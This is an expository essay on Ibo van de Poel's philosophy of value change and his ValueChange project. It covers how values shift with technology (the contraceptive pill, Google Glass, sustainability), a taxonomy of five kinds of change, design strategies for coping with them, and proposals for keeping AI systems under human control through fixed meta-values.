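# Ibo van de Poel's theory of value change and the ValueChange project

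## What it means for a value to change

Ibo van de Poel is a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. His theory of value change addresses a problem in the ethics of design. Engineers build a technology to serve the values of their own time, but people use it for decades, during which their values shift. A value here is a notion of what is good or desirable, such as privacy or safety. The theory grew out of value-sensitive design, in which designers build moral and social values into a technology as they design it. They have to choose those values early, and their methods have mostly treated the choice as final.

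Energy and transport systems are the standard example. Sustainability was not yet a central value when engineers planned many of the systems now in use, and their successors are struggling to make them more sustainable because infrastructure such as a power grid can't be replaced quickly. Another example is the internet, whose builders wanted to keep everything that anyone posted, according to Delft Design for Values' interview with van de Poel, *How to Ensure that Changing Norms and Values Are Embedded* (2019). Many people now want a right to be forgotten, which the internet does not readily provide.

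The European Research Council gave van de Poel about 2.5 million euros to work on the problem. According to TU Delft's *2.5 million euro ERC grant for Ibo van de Poel*, he planned to hire three PhD students and two postdocs for five years. The project, ValueChange, ran from 2018 to 2023. CORDIS's *Design for changing values*, a report in the European Union's research database, sets out five objectives:

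- find a notion of value that fits sociotechnical systems (systems made up of technologies, people and institutions, such as an electricity grid) and that can account for change
- develop a taxonomy of value changes and identify the mechanisms behind them
- extend existing accounts of how single artefacts embody values to whole systems
- study value change empirically in energy systems and in AI and robots
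- develop design strategies that cope with value change better than value-sensitive design does

Six lines of research followed these aims closely. One was on energy and another was on AI and robotics, where the team mainly studied household robots and voice assistants.

### Personal values and social values

Whether a value can change depends on what one means by "value". In *Understanding value change*, Van de Poel (2022) starts by distinguishing two notions that social scientists use side by side.

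Many psychologists think of values as part of a person's character. Shalom Schwartz's version, the most influential, defines them as beliefs about desirable ends or behaviour that hold across situations, guide a person's choices, and differ in importance. He counts ten basic values and considers them universal because all people have to meet bodily needs, live with others, and keep their group alive. Some of the ten reinforce each other and others conflict, so a person who gives more weight to one tends to give less to those that conflict with it. Because the list is closed, his theory implies that sustainability did not emerge as a new value in the late twentieth century, but that people started to give more weight to something they already valued.

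Sociologists more often treat values as shared social facts. An individual may reject such a value but cannot simply ignore it, because other people expect her to respect it and will punish her or ask her to explain herself if she doesn't. On this view, much more can change. A group can acquire a new value, come to understand an old one differently, or rank its values differently, and a value can gain or lose adherents. Conflicting values can coexist in one society.

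The two kinds of value can come apart to a surprising degree. Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms, describes a situation she calls pluralistic ignorance. Take a group in which everyone believes that all the others follow a certain norm, and that all the others think one ought to follow it. Very likely everyone will then comply, even if every single member privately dislikes the norm. Each expects punishment for deviating, and nobody finds out what the rest think because the subject is taboo. Bicchieri's example is female genital cutting: surveys in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso find low support for a practice that is nonetheless widespread. (Not everywhere, though. In Chad support and prevalence are about equal, and in Yemen more people support the practice than undergo it.)

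Van de Poel thinks that an analogous argument applies to values. A society could then hold a value, and its members could act on it, even though none of them would endorse it if asked privately. This is plausible, but the argument is harder to make for values than for norms. People can watch each other follow a norm, but they have to infer a value from what others praise and the reasons they give, so it is less clear what everyone would have to be wrong about. A gap between support and practice is also only indirect evidence of pluralistic ignorance. To establish it, a researcher would have to ask people what they think their neighbours believe as well. If the argument does extend to values, a social value that rests on mutual misreading could collapse quickly, with hardly anyone changing their mind.

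### How to explain a change

Van de Poel takes three rules for explaining value change from the French sociologist Raymond Boudon.

One approach is to explain particular changes. Researchers can use evidence to explain why sexual morality in the Netherlands loosened after the pill arrived, but not why values change in general. Van de Poel concludes that value change has no general laws and no single underlying cause, such as class struggle or technology, that explains every case. Researchers can look for recurring mechanisms, but they have to show in each case that a given mechanism was at work.

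Another rule is to trace the change to what individuals did. Only people act, though technologies and institutions influence what they do. A full explanation therefore starts from a large-scale circumstance, shows how it changed individuals' options, and shows how their responses together produced a new large-scale result, even if none of them intended or foresaw it.

Finally, those responses have to make sense from the point of view of the person acting. This idea goes back to Max Weber, who allowed for actions based on calculation, principle, emotion or habit. Van de Poel also uses it to bring the psychologists and the sociologists together. Social values are part of the situation a person faces, while her personal values affect what she wants and how she sees that situation.

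(The rules fit a little awkwardly with a project that promised "a theory of value change". If there are no laws to find, such a theory can only be a stock of distinctions and mechanisms, which is roughly what the project's second objective asks for.)

An explanation of this kind shows why people's values changed, but not whether the change was good. Neither answer settles whether moral values themselves changed, as opposed to people's views of them. Van de Poel calls the first question descriptive and the other two normative. He insists on keeping the three questions separate, partly because one can judge a change without believing that moral values themselves ever change. Someone who thinks moral values are eternal can still say that a society has moved closer to them or further away. She might also judge the change morally neutral, or admit that she can't tell. With new technologies, people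 may be unable to tell because the technologies create situations nobody has experienced.

### The contraceptive pill in the Netherlands

Van de Poel's worked example is the contraceptive pill, which reached the Netherlands in the early 1960s, when a conservative sexual morality prevailed. In the decades that followed, sex outside marriage became widely acceptable. Tsjalling Swierstra, a philosopher who studies how technology helps change morality (technomoral change), called the pill "a motor of moral change". He also warned against overstating its effect, since many Dutch people kept the old morality and others might have dropped it anyway.

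Van de Poel argues that the pill differed from condoms because taking it had no direct connection with having sex. A woman could use it for medical reasons without planning to sleep with anyone, and this made it less of a taboo. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were using it, and it seems unlikely that all of them wanted a looser sexual morality. He finds it too simple to say that the old norms gave way because the pill made casual sex less risky and so let more people disregard them, since condoms had existed for centuries.

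Doctors mattered too. *Orale contraceptie* (1980), an editorial in a Dutch medical journal, recalled that associations had given most of the help with birth control until the pill moved that work to family doctors. Van de Poel writes that family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because existing ones often failed and they did not want to cause more abortions. The pill rarely failed, so the same worry became a reason to prescribe it. But the abortion rate hardly changed. In a shift nobody had intended, people came to see pregnancy as something to plan, and so became less willing to accept an accidental one.

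Two economists, Marie and Zwiers (2023), provide harder evidence on the doctors in *Religious Barriers to Birth Control Access*. They studied what happened after 1970, when women under 21 gained legal access to the pill. In areas where parties that favoured the pill had a vote share one standard deviation higher, women who gained access as minors were 12% less likely to become mothers before 21 and 6% less likely to marry by that age. These effects disappeared where more of the local doctors and pharmacists opposed the pill on religious grounds. So even under the same law, the pill's effects depended on whether doctors and pharmacists would provide it, as van de Poel's second rule would lead one to expect. But Marie and Zwiers measured births, marriages, education and wealth, not values, so their result supports only one link in the explanation.

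Van de Poel acknowledges that the explanation also needs people who already wanted something different. Citing the sociologist Evert Ketting, he holds that private values had begun to shift by about 1963, while the dominant social value had not. He connects the private shift with a slow change between generations in an increasingly affluent society. So the pill helps to explain how the private change became public, but not why it began.

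Ketting's figures in *De seksuele revolutie van jongeren*, an article on the sexual revolution among young people, only partly support the claim that private values changed first. In 1965, when the pill was already on sale, just 21% of Dutch adults thought sex before marriage permissible; by 1975, 58% did. There are no opinion data for young people from before 1968. Ketting can show that behaviour changed early. About 7% of the women who turned twenty in the 1940s had had sex before that age, and the share rose to 19% by the early 1960s, whereas he dates the change in the norm to around 1970. But early behaviour is weak evidence of early values, because people break norms they believe in. Ketting raises the possibility that girls in the 1960s were doing more than they thought they should.

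Generational change cannot explain the speed either. The survey covered people aged 21 to 64, and only about a quarter of such a group turns over in ten years, or somewhat more given the post-war baby boom. Even if every newcomer approved of premarital sex and everyone who left the group had disapproved, approval would not have risen by 37 points. Some adults must have changed their minds after the pill arrived, perhaps because of it.

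The pill's spread was also partly a result of the value change that it helped along. Until 1969 the Dutch Morality Law forbade anyone to advertise or openly offer contraceptives, and in the early years doctors prescribed the pill mainly to married women who already had many children. Marie and Zwiers note that changing norms about the family were among the reasons for the law's repeal. None of this refutes van de Poel, who offers only an outline of an explanation, but it does make it a poor summary to say that the pill changed sexual morality.

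### Can moral values themselves change?

Van de Poel takes no position on whether the sexual revolution was a good thing. One can accept his whole explanation and still welcome or deplore the change. He then compares two families of philosophical theory on the harder question of whether moral values can change at all.

Desire-based theories make values depend on what people desire. They easily explain how we know about values, why values move us to act, and how values can change, since desires change. But they face the problem of relativism, because if a society came to desire something vile, the theory would seem to make it good. Defenders therefore appeal to refined desires, such as those people would have under ideal conditions (for example, if they were fully informed), or second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker who craves a cigarette may have a second-order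 desire not to crave it. Values based on refined desires would change less often, though they still could. However, second-order desires can be as objectionable as any others, and deciding which conditions are ideal already relies on values.

The philosopher Graham Oddie explored a more ingenious repair. People who care about each other have reason to adjust their desires to one another's. Oddie shows that, under fairly mild conditions, a whole group will then converge on the same desires, which makes those desires a plausible candidate for shared values. But if the group includes one egoist who cares only about himself, everyone may end up wanting what he wants. Oddie concludes that part of value can never be reduced to desire, and van de Poel agrees.

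Realists hold that values exist independently of anyone's mind. This gives them a firm basis for criticising a society's values, but makes it harder to explain how people come to know about values, why such knowledge should motivate anyone, and why people disagree so much. Value change is even harder for them to explain, because many realists care chiefly about intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties, and think of values as universal and timeless. A realist can say that people in 1960 were wrong about sex, but can't easily say that their views were right then and would be wrong now.

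Van de Poel proposes a position between the two, in which values are beliefs about what is good. Many psychologists already think of values this way, and one can understand social values as beliefs about what other people believe to be good. A change of values is then a change of belief, and it is justified when new information or experience justifies the new belief. This account suits technology well because nobody has experience of a new device before people use it, and some of its effects appear only years later. People learn new facts from those effects, and they may also learn which values are at stake. A design based on the best knowledge of its day can therefore become unacceptable later, even if its designers made no error of reasoning.

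On the most natural reading, this lets only our knowledge of values change, not the values themselves. Van de Poel says nearly as much when he writes that such a change can occur without any change in "what is valuable in a more objective, moral sense". He adds that the practical effect may be similar.

In *Not a Good Fix*, Klenk and van de Poel (2023) define value change as change in values themselves, as distinct from people's convictions about them. By that definition, the 2022 proposal does not describe value change. Their example is the Junkers G.38, an airliner that carried up to 34 passengers in great comfort and was an excellent civil aircraft in the 1930s but would be a poor one now. Experts today would not say that the experts of the 1930s were mistaken, so Klenk and van de Poel conclude that the plane's value changed and that opinions followed. They then test Judith Jarvis Thomson's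 theory that a kind of thing (umbrella, toaster, aircraft) itself sets the standard for being a good one. They argue that the theory fails because a kind that fixes its own standard cannot take on a new standard without becoming a different kind, but they do not offer a theory that succeeds.

Their example does not clearly show a change in value. Perhaps a good airliner has always been one that serves its passengers well compared with the alternatives and does no undue harm. If so, the verdict on the G.38 reversed because the alternatives improved, while the underlying value stayed the same. Klenk and van de Poel would answer that sustainability has since become one of the standards for a good aircraft. But a critic can reply that emissions matter now because of the harm they do, and that harm has always mattered.

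The pill raises this difficulty too. Van de Poel doubts that the sexual revolution changed what is morally good, since he sees "no obvious factor" that would justify such a change. The lower risk of unwanted pregnancy is a fairly obvious candidate. In the early 1960s, by Ketting's account, pregnancy was the reason for almost 80% of teenage marriages. Births from premarital conceptions then fell from 18 per thousand girls aged 15 to 19 in 1970 to 4 in 1985, as contraception and abortion became available. If the case against premarital sex rested partly on its consequences for young women and their children, the pill removed part of that case. Whether this counts as a new moral value or an old one with new implications depends on how finely one distinguishes values, and van de Poel's 2022 article gives no rule for that.

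This account also leaves open whether the good exists independently of our beliefs about it. If it does, experience improves our knowledge of the good but doesn't change the good itself. If the good is only what we justifiably believe it to be, values do change, but two communities with different experiences could be justified in opposite beliefs, which brings back relativism. The question may not matter much for what a designer builds, since either way she has reason to build something that others can alter later. It matters more for how she should judge earlier designers who left out sustainability, since they were ignorant of what it demanded on the first view but right, at the time, to leave it out on the second.

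## Five kinds of value change and how to design for them

A designer who wants to leave room for changing values has to know what sort of change to expect. Van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, proposed a taxonomy of five kinds, along with some technical features that help a design to cope with them. The article appeared online in 2018 and in print in 2021. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, a commentary that van de Poel co-wrote, illustrated the five kinds for engineers:

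- A new value emerges. Sustainability is the team's example.
- An existing value becomes relevant to a technology. People have always valued health, but it became a concern in the design of wind turbines only after studies found that their noise can disturb people nearby and harm their mental health.
- Priorities shift. Car designers used to concentrate on protecting drivers and passengers, and have gradually paid more attention to cyclists and pedestrians.
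- People come to understand a value differently. They used to think of privacy mainly in terms of space, such as a room of one's own, and now think of it mainly in terms of data.
- People specify a value differently, which means that they translate it into different norms and design requirements. When the European Union outlawed battery cages, farmers had to house their hens differently, though neither the idea of animal welfare nor its importance need have changed.

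Reinterpreting a value is easy to confuse with respecifying it, but van de Poel's value hierarchy can distinguish them. In this hierarchy, design requirements exist for the sake of norms, and norms for the sake of values. For example, animal welfare supports the norm that hens should be able to move about, and that norm supports a minimum floor area per hen. Respecifying a value changes the norms or requirements for one technology without changing the value itself, whereas reinterpreting it changes what people mean by the value and so can affect every technology designed for it. Engineers who think of privacy as control over data might encrypt everything a camera records and still upset people who don't want a camera in the living room.

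*Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* applies the hierarchy to industrial biotechnology, where engineers can now work on genetic safeguards that build biosafety into the organism itself, but companies' safety practices have hardly changed. The study treats this as a case of value specification, which it argues "does not simply happen". Value specification is the taxonomy's term for the outcome, but somebody still has to write the new norms and persuade others to adopt them.

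Value change also differs from value conflict. A heavier car body may protect passengers better but use more fuel, so safety and sustainability conflict, and this conflict can last for decades without anyone's values changing. But a shift in priorities changes which compromise people will accept.

### Where the kinds overlap

Van Der Weij and colleagues acknowledge that their car example fits two of the five kinds of value change. If the safety of people inside the car and the safety of people outside it are separate values, designers changed their priorities. If both belong to a single value, safety, designers specified that value differently.

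An invented example suggests that this is only a difference of description. Car X scores 9 for protecting its occupants and 3 for protecting everyone else, while car Y scores 7 for both. If occupants count for 80% and others for 20%, X wins by 7.8 to 7. If both groups count equally, Y wins by 7 to 6. Engineers who use the same percentages will choose the same car, whether they call those percentages the priorities of two values or the specification of one.

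Most of the other examples allow the same move. One could treat spatial and informational privacy as two values, one of which has become more important relative to the other. Sustainability looks new unless one counts it as a form of concern for future generations, which is much older. The team is not quite consistent here. It describes truth and harm prevention as "new values" that emerged after fake news and polarisation had spread on social media, where many people had at first cared mainly about free speech. But truth is hardly a new value, and under the team's own definitions this is a case of a value becoming relevant to a technology.

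So the classification, like the verdict on the pill, depends on how finely one distinguishes values. (4TU's profile *Ibo van de Poel* lists a later paper of his, from 2025, on the related distinction between generic and specific concepts.) The level of detail matters little when one judges a finished design, but it can affect what a designer notices. If her list has a single line for safety, she may conclude at every review that nothing has changed, even as the public starts to care about cyclists. Splitting every value as finely as possible would make the list unmanageable. A reasonable compromise is to split a value when some people gain and others lose, as with drivers and cyclists.

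The wind turbines raise a different problem, which remains however the case is described. As with aircraft emissions, people learned about a harm, and their values may not have changed. An engineer has to redesign the turbine either way, but noise measurements and health studies would have revealed the problem to her, while a survey of people's values would not.

The taxonomy also leaves out some kinds of value change. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, cites a list that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher published in 1967. Much of it roughly matches van de Poel's. People acquire values, rescale some relative to others, "redeploy" them to cover new things, and "restandardize" them by changing the scale on which they judge success. But Rescher also included abandoning values and redistributing them within society, which have no obvious place among the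 five kinds. Abandonment may be a minor omission, since one could treat it as a value's priority falling to zero.

Redistribution is more serious because the values of different groups can change in different ways at the same time. Nickel's example is the sexual revolution in the United States. Many Black Americans encountered the pill alongside forced sterilisation and a stigma on Black fertility, so their values started out different and changed in a different direction from the usual story of a move from chastity to sexual freedom. Van de Poel's five kinds describe what changes but not whose values change. A designer who asks how much society now cares about privacy may get an average of two groups whose values are diverging.

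### Anticipation, experiments and monitoring

One way to prepare for value change is to anticipate it. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend techno-ethical scenarios, which describe how a technology and people's morality might develop together. The writer first sketches current moral views, then works out which controversies the technology may provoke, and finally asks how people might settle them, since a settlement may involve a change of values. De Wildt and Schweizer built scenarios for voice assistants and gene-drive organisms using a more formal method, cross-impact balances, which finds combinations of developments that are consistent with one another. Danaher and Sætra used case studies to examine how technology changes people's perception of truth and trust, for instance by altering the burdens and benefits of getting at them. The team also suggests science fiction as a less demanding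 source of ideas.

TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023) gives three scenarios for self-driving cars. In the first, individuals still own and control their cars but get more help from the technology, and responsibility for accidents becomes more important. In the second, fully self-driving cars become door-to-door public transport, and people may care less about individual freedom and control and more about accessibility and justice in transport. In the third, people own their cars but a central system directs traffic, which makes it possible to address safety, sustainability and accessibility. Nobody knows which scenario will happen, but accessibility figures in two of the three, so designing for it is a fairly safe choice.

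Some effects of a technology appear only once it is in use, when it may be hard to withdraw. The team therefore also recommends small experiments, such as giving people a prototype and following up with questionnaires and focus groups.

TU Delft gives the example of Uber, whose app needed to protect privacy and be transparent. People discovered only once it was in use that it contributed to violence against women, including rape and murder. Better screening of drivers, an emergency button and a way to share one's ride with trusted contacts came later. TU Delft argues that companies should discover such effects as early as possible, ideally in a pilot.

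A pilot might well have missed this one. Suppose, for illustration, that one ride in 100,000 leads to an assault. A pilot of 10,000 rides would then have about a 90% chance of recording none. Talking with women about getting into strangers' cars at night would probably have been more useful, and would have cost little. To catch harms that are both rare and hard to imagine, a company has to keep watching after the launch.

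So the team wants designers to keep working on a product throughout its life, monitoring the values at stake and redesigning the product where necessary. Designers can use ValueMonitor, a tool that traces values in texts even where the writers don't name them, or large opinion surveys such as the World Values Survey. These sources reveal only descriptive change, so evidence that people care less about privacy than they used to doesn't by itself justify collecting more of their data.

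*Value Change Sensitive Design* (2025), a book chapter, takes monitoring further. It criticizes value-sensitive design for traditionally assuming a mostly fixed structure in which a few parts change. The chapter draws on process philosophy, which treats change as basic, and on Niklas Luhmann's theory of social systems to propose a framework in which every part can change. Researchers use its diagramming tool to mark an event, set a window of time around it, and track what happened to a project's values and other core elements during it. They then look for causes with two methods from historical analysis. Path dependence analysis examines how earlier choices narrowed later ones, and process tracing follows the chain of causes step by step. The framework could help with redistribution and other changes that the five kinds handle badly. But its methods are better suited to explaining past changes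 than to warning of future ones, and a company would need to keep good records for years to use them.

### Adaptable, flexible and robust designs

Designers can also build a technology that copes with changes they did not foresee. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend three strategies from van de Poel's original article.

An adaptable technology is one whose composition or configuration people can change, such as an app with adjustable settings or a modular building that its owners can rearrange for a new function. A technology that is flexible in use stays physically the same but allows people to use it in different ways, such as a thermostat that they can operate by hand instead of leaving it to an automatic controller. A value-robust design continues to work and serve the relevant values without anyone altering it, even if people rank, understand or specify those values differently.

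*Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons* applies these ideas to care. If a device is adaptable, a caregiver who comes to value efficiency less could turn off some of its automated features. A granddaughter who at first felt uneasy about monitoring her grandmother through a wearable might come to value the reassurance and use the same device to check on her often. The second case shows flexibility in use, but also why such flexibility can be slightly worrying. Whoever controls the device can use it to suit their own values, and the grandmother may not have changed her mind about surveillance.

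Flexibility can also make a technology less safe. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, discusses a chainsaw that runs only if the user presses both a lock-out switch and the rear handle. The designers have removed a way of using the saw, and he thinks the gain in safety is worth it. But he generally favours leaving some room for deliberate human intervention, so that people can respond to unexpected effects. It also lets users have different priorities from the designers, which he considers desirable on democratic grounds.

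The team distinguishes value robustness from technical robustness, which is the capacity to keep performing a function when conditions change. A building that uses energy equally well in a hotter climate is technically robust. Technical robustness can make a technology worse at handling value change, because designers may achieve it by reducing adaptability and flexibility. The care article describes only technical robustness when it summarises van de Poel's third strategy, which suggests that the two are easy to confuse.

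The definition of value robustness mentions priorities, meanings and specifications, but not values that are new or newly relevant. A designer can provide for those only if somebody has thought of them in advance, as in TU Delft's suggestion to give up a little performance now for privacy and sustainability, in case these become more important. For a value that nobody has thought of, adaptability and flexibility are the better protection.

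All of this takes time and money, and van de Poel accepts that designers cannot use every method in every project. How far they should go depends on the technology and the design process.

### Best on average or good enough?

The team explains value robustness in two ways. A robust design should still be "good enough" if people rank, understand or specify its values differently. The team also tells designers to list several sets of values and pick the option that "scores best on average" over them. These two rules can lead to different choices. In an invented example that shows this, three designs receive scores out of 10 under three sets of values, the first of which is today's.

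| Design | Today's values | Second set | Third set | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2 | 5.3 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 2 |

A designer who optimises for today's values picks A. C has the best average. If "good enough" means at least 5 under every set, only B passes.

C has the highest average because its two scores of 9 make up for the 2, but whether they should depends on what the 2 stands for. The trade seems fair if people with the third set of values would find C a bit wasteful, but if they would find it dangerous, it is hard to see how its popularity under other values could compensate. Designers already have a concept for such minimum standards, the value threshold. *Introduction to Topical Collection*, an overview of work on changing values and energy systems, lists it separately from conflicts and their trade-offs.

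A simple average also treats the three sets as equally likely. Suppose the designer instead gives the third set a probability *p* and divides the rest equally between the other two. C beats B by 2 points under today's values and by 3 under the second set, but loses by 4 under the third. Its expected lead is therefore 2.5(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, which falls to zero when *p* is about 0.38. If she thinks the third set is more likely than that, which is only slightly above one in three, the weighted average favours B.

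The minimum rule needs no probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody can estimate them. But its result depends on where she sets the minimum, since no design passes at 7 and all of them pass at 2. It also depends on which sets she lists. If she adds a far-fetched fourth set under which B scores 1, B fails as well.

Adaptability also matters. If the owners can cheaply convert C once the third set of values arrives, they won't have to live with the 2 for long, and C is probably the best choice. But if C is a dam or a power station, they may be stuck with it for fifty years, and the case for B is much stronger.

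### AI and changing values

Explainability is van de Poel's main example of a value that AI has made prominent. He writes in *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022) that people articulated this value in response to the opaqueness of machine learning. He calls it only "(somewhat)" new, which is sensible because people have long expected officials and doctors to give reasons for their decisions. One could equally describe explainability as accountability specified for a new technology. He expects AI to raise further moral problems that require new values, and suggests designing systems that people can adjust later.

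An AI system might also make the adjustments itself. CORDIS mentions technology that could autonomously trace value change in society and adapt to it, and adds that this would raise further societal and ethical questions. The project's report does not list these questions, but research outside the project gives concrete examples of some.

*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) argues that AI systems must be able to adapt as values evolve. For instance, if awareness of environmental sustainability grows, they may need to put it ahead of other values. Many people think that this change was for the better, but a system that simply followed public opinion would also demote sustainability if people lost interest in it. It would track descriptive value change but could not determine whether the change was justified.

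The paper also recommends Schwartz's theory as a starting point for building values into systems. A system that relied only on the theory's closed list of values could register new priorities among them but not a new value. The paper describes a procedure that ends by aggregating different people's values, which could hide the diverging groups that Nickel describes.

Another difficulty is that AI systems can influence what people value. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. This is harder when a system adapts to its users. If it has nudged them towards a value and then detects that they hold it, its designers may mistake the system's influence for a change in society.

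Van de Poel worries about a different kind of drift, in which an AI system that learns from its environment may "disembody" a value, meaning that it adapts so that it no longer promotes a value it was designed for. Careful design at the start will not prevent this, because the system's later behaviour depends on how it evolves. Some researchers want to give AI systems moral capacities so that they can keep themselves within bounds. He objects that AI was still very far from having such capacities, an argument that depends on the state of the technology when he wrote. His other objection, that complex systems built to control their environment often produce more unintended consequences, would also apply to very capable systems.

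His alternative is to keep people in control of how AI systems evolve. He proposes that designers build in "meta-values", including reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability, as hard constraints that the system cannot alter. For example, a system could store earlier versions of itself so that people can return to one if it develops badly. He leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off the list because he thinks that what counts as fair or harmful depends too much on context and is too likely to change. He would have designers handle these values separately and keep them open to revision.

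Returning to a stored version helps only when the system has drifted and society's values have not changed, because the old version serves the old values. Van de Poel acknowledges that it also doesn't undo what the system did in the meantime.

Declaring some values immutable is also odd in a theory of value change. Van de Poel plausibly says that fairness and harm are more open to change than reversibility, but he does not make the same comparison for transparency or accountability. His account of explainability suggests that people's ideas about both are still developing. Reversibility is the easiest of the four to fix in advance, since engineers can test whether an earlier version still runs. Accountability depends on people and institutions as well as software, so a technical constraint cannot guarantee it.

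## How technology changes values: an explanation built on Dewey

The five kinds of value change describe outcomes but don't explain how a pair of glasses or a search engine could lead a society to revise its idea of privacy. In 2022 van de Poel and Olya Kudina, another philosopher of technology at TU Delft, proposed an explanation based on the work of John Dewey (1859–1952), an American philosopher and educator. Dewey was a pragmatist in the sense that he judged ideas by how well they help people deal with the situations they face.

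Dewey cared less about values than about the activity of valuing, and he used the word "value" for three different things. Suppose the people of a town dislike the smell of their river. Their dislike is an immediate value, an unreflective reaction that Dewey thought no argument could settle. But they can ask whether they ought to feel that way, since wanting something, he wrote, "only raises the question of its desirability". If they decide to clean the river and do so, the clean river is a value in a second sense, because their judgement, which for Dewey included the action, brought it into existence. After many such cases, people form abstract ideas, such as public health, that they apply to new situations. These are generalized values, the third sense, and Dewey regarded them as hypotheses that people test whenever they use them.

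Dewey used the word "inquiry" for the process of reflection and experiment. It begins with an indeterminate situation, one that feels unsettled before anyone can say what the problem is. People first work out what is wrong. Then they think of a solution, often by reinterpreting a rule that worked in a similar case, and try it out. If the situation still feels unsettled, they try something else. Dewey thought people can't fix their ends in advance and look for means afterwards, because they can't tell whether an end is desirable without considering what it takes to reach it.

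Van de Poel and Kudina depart from Dewey by reserving the word "value" for generalized values. They define values as "evaluative devices that carry over from earlier experiences", which people in a society share to some extent. Values help people notice what is morally at stake, evaluate the situation, think of possible actions, judge whether an action has resolved the situation, and justify what they did. A value can suggest an action but does not dictate one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, concern for privacy was a reason to build contact-tracing apps that stored data on people's phones rather than in a central database.

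In another text from the same year, van de Poel described values as beliefs about what is good. The two descriptions are partly compatible, since one can believe a hypothesis. But unlike tools, which are more or less useful, beliefs are true or false, and this difference matters when judging whether a change of values was an improvement.

### How a technology sets off a change

According to van de Poel and Kudina, a new technology can put people in a situation for which they have no settled response. Some feel uneasy, and their unease conflicts with a generalized value they would normally rely on, perhaps because that value implies that nothing is wrong. The conflict leads them to inquire, and the inquiry may change the value. If their reaction agrees with the value, they probably have no reason to inquire.

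Technology changes values indirectly, by creating circumstances that people have to interpret. Those circumstances can arise regardless of what anyone believes or wants, and whether a solution works also depends largely on the external world. But the process requires unease, which is psychological, so a harmful technology that troubles nobody would not set it off. Van de Poel and Kudina expect the process to repeat, since people often respond to a problem by introducing a new technology that creates further problems.

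Their simplest illustration involves no technology. Jane is very hungry and has to share four slices of bread with her brother Bob. She immediately wants all four, but she also values justice, which she would normally take to mean equal shares. She finds that she is hungrier than Bob and that in his place she would be satisfied with one slice, so she concludes that she can take three.

This is value dynamism, because Jane has reinterpreted justice for one lunch while the generalized value stays the same. If she and many other people keep reaching similar conclusions, about other goods as well as bread, their society may come to understand justice as distribution according to need, which would be value adaptation. People may go on using the older interpretation too.

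To illustrate value emergence, they imagine a society that does not yet have a value of justice. Whoever has food keeps it, and the others get angry. Since most people sometimes have food and sometimes don't, some find out that sharing works better. At first this is only a local solution, or "proto-value". It becomes a generalized value once other people have reached the same solution and apply it in new situations.

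Jane's conclusion is suspiciously convenient, because hungry people have a motive to conclude that justice means distribution according to need. A value that changed in this way might reflect their hunger more than anything they had learned. Van de Poel and Kudina remark that Jane should really involve Bob in the inquiry. That is good advice for two people, but it is harder to follow when a technology affects millions of strangers.

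### Google Glass, forgetting and sustainability

In 2013 Google introduced Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and an internet connection. The company paid a lot of attention to privacy, which it understood as users' control over their own information. This did not help the people around those users, who couldn't tell whether a wearer was filming them on a date or in a gym locker room. Critics called it "the end of privacy as we know it". People began to think of privacy in other ways, for example as the courtesy of not paying close attention to strangers.

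Van de Poel and Kudina treat the Glass case as dynamism insofar as the new ideas remained specific to Glass, and as adaptation insofar as they influenced the wider debate about privacy. In his own summary of the article, Van de Poel classifies the case as dynamism and says that the general understanding of privacy did not change. The article's more cautious reading seems better, since he cites no evidence about the later debate.

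The right to be forgotten is their example of adaptation. The internet's builders wanted it to store everything, but people then suffered from what it stored. A teacher could lose a job over an old Facebook photo with bottles of alcohol in it, and someone who had served a sentence long ago could fail to find work because the conviction came up first on Google. People asked for such material to be taken down, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Costeja González case that people could have some search results about themselves removed.

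Van de Poel and Kudina concede that this case could fit any of their three dynamics. A reviewer had pointed out that a British law of 1974 already allowed people to put some criminal convictions behind them, and that courts had weighed celebrities' privacy against the public's right to know. On that view, the courts only reinterpreted existing values for a new technology, which is dynamism. But one could also call the right to be forgotten a new value, since it seems to be the opposite of the value the internet began with.

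The answer depends on which earlier value one starts from. It is more natural to say that people extended an old idea of second chances to search engines than that they adapted a value of remembering everything into one of forgetting. Adaptation then seems the best description, because the result was a general right and not just a solution for one person.

Sustainability is their example of emergence. Plato and the Roman writer Columella already worried about the effects of farming and mining, and the term dates from 1713, when it was used in connection with replenishing German forests. But until the 1960s people mostly thought of economic and technological development as progress. The atomic bombs, the damage that pesticides did to wildlife and later the Chernobyl disaster made them more aware of its dangers. Television brought vivid images of environmental harm to a wide public, and local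 worries grew into a global concern. In 1987 the Brundtland report, written by a United Nations commission, presented sustainable development as a way to reconcile the need for development with the limits to growth.

This history does not fully fit the category of emergent values, which are not supposed to adapt earlier ones. Van de Poel and Kudina describe the global scope of sustainability as a new aspect of a notion that already existed. Their best defence is their definition of a value. A rule for managing forests is not yet something that a whole society shares, so there was arguably no generalized value to adapt. *Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) also treats sustainability as new, because it doesn't seem to reduce to familiar goods such as pleasure, health or knowledge. But relying on the definition makes emergence depend heavily on how widely people share an idea, so almost any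 value would count as new once it spread beyond a small group.

### What the three dynamics leave out

The three dynamics match van de Poel's five kinds of value change only in part:

| Kind of change | Closest dynamic |
|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Value emergence |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | None, unless people also reinterpret the value |
| Priorities shift | None |
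| People understand a value differently | Value adaptation |
| People specify a value differently | Value dynamism |

Van de Poel and Kudina also mention shifts in priority among values. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health and safety became more important relative to economic welfare, democracy and privacy, though this change later partly reversed. People kept running into situations that called for health as a value, and they did not need to reinterpret it. An existing value can similarly become relevant when people use it to notice what is at stake in a new situation, as happened with health and wind turbines.

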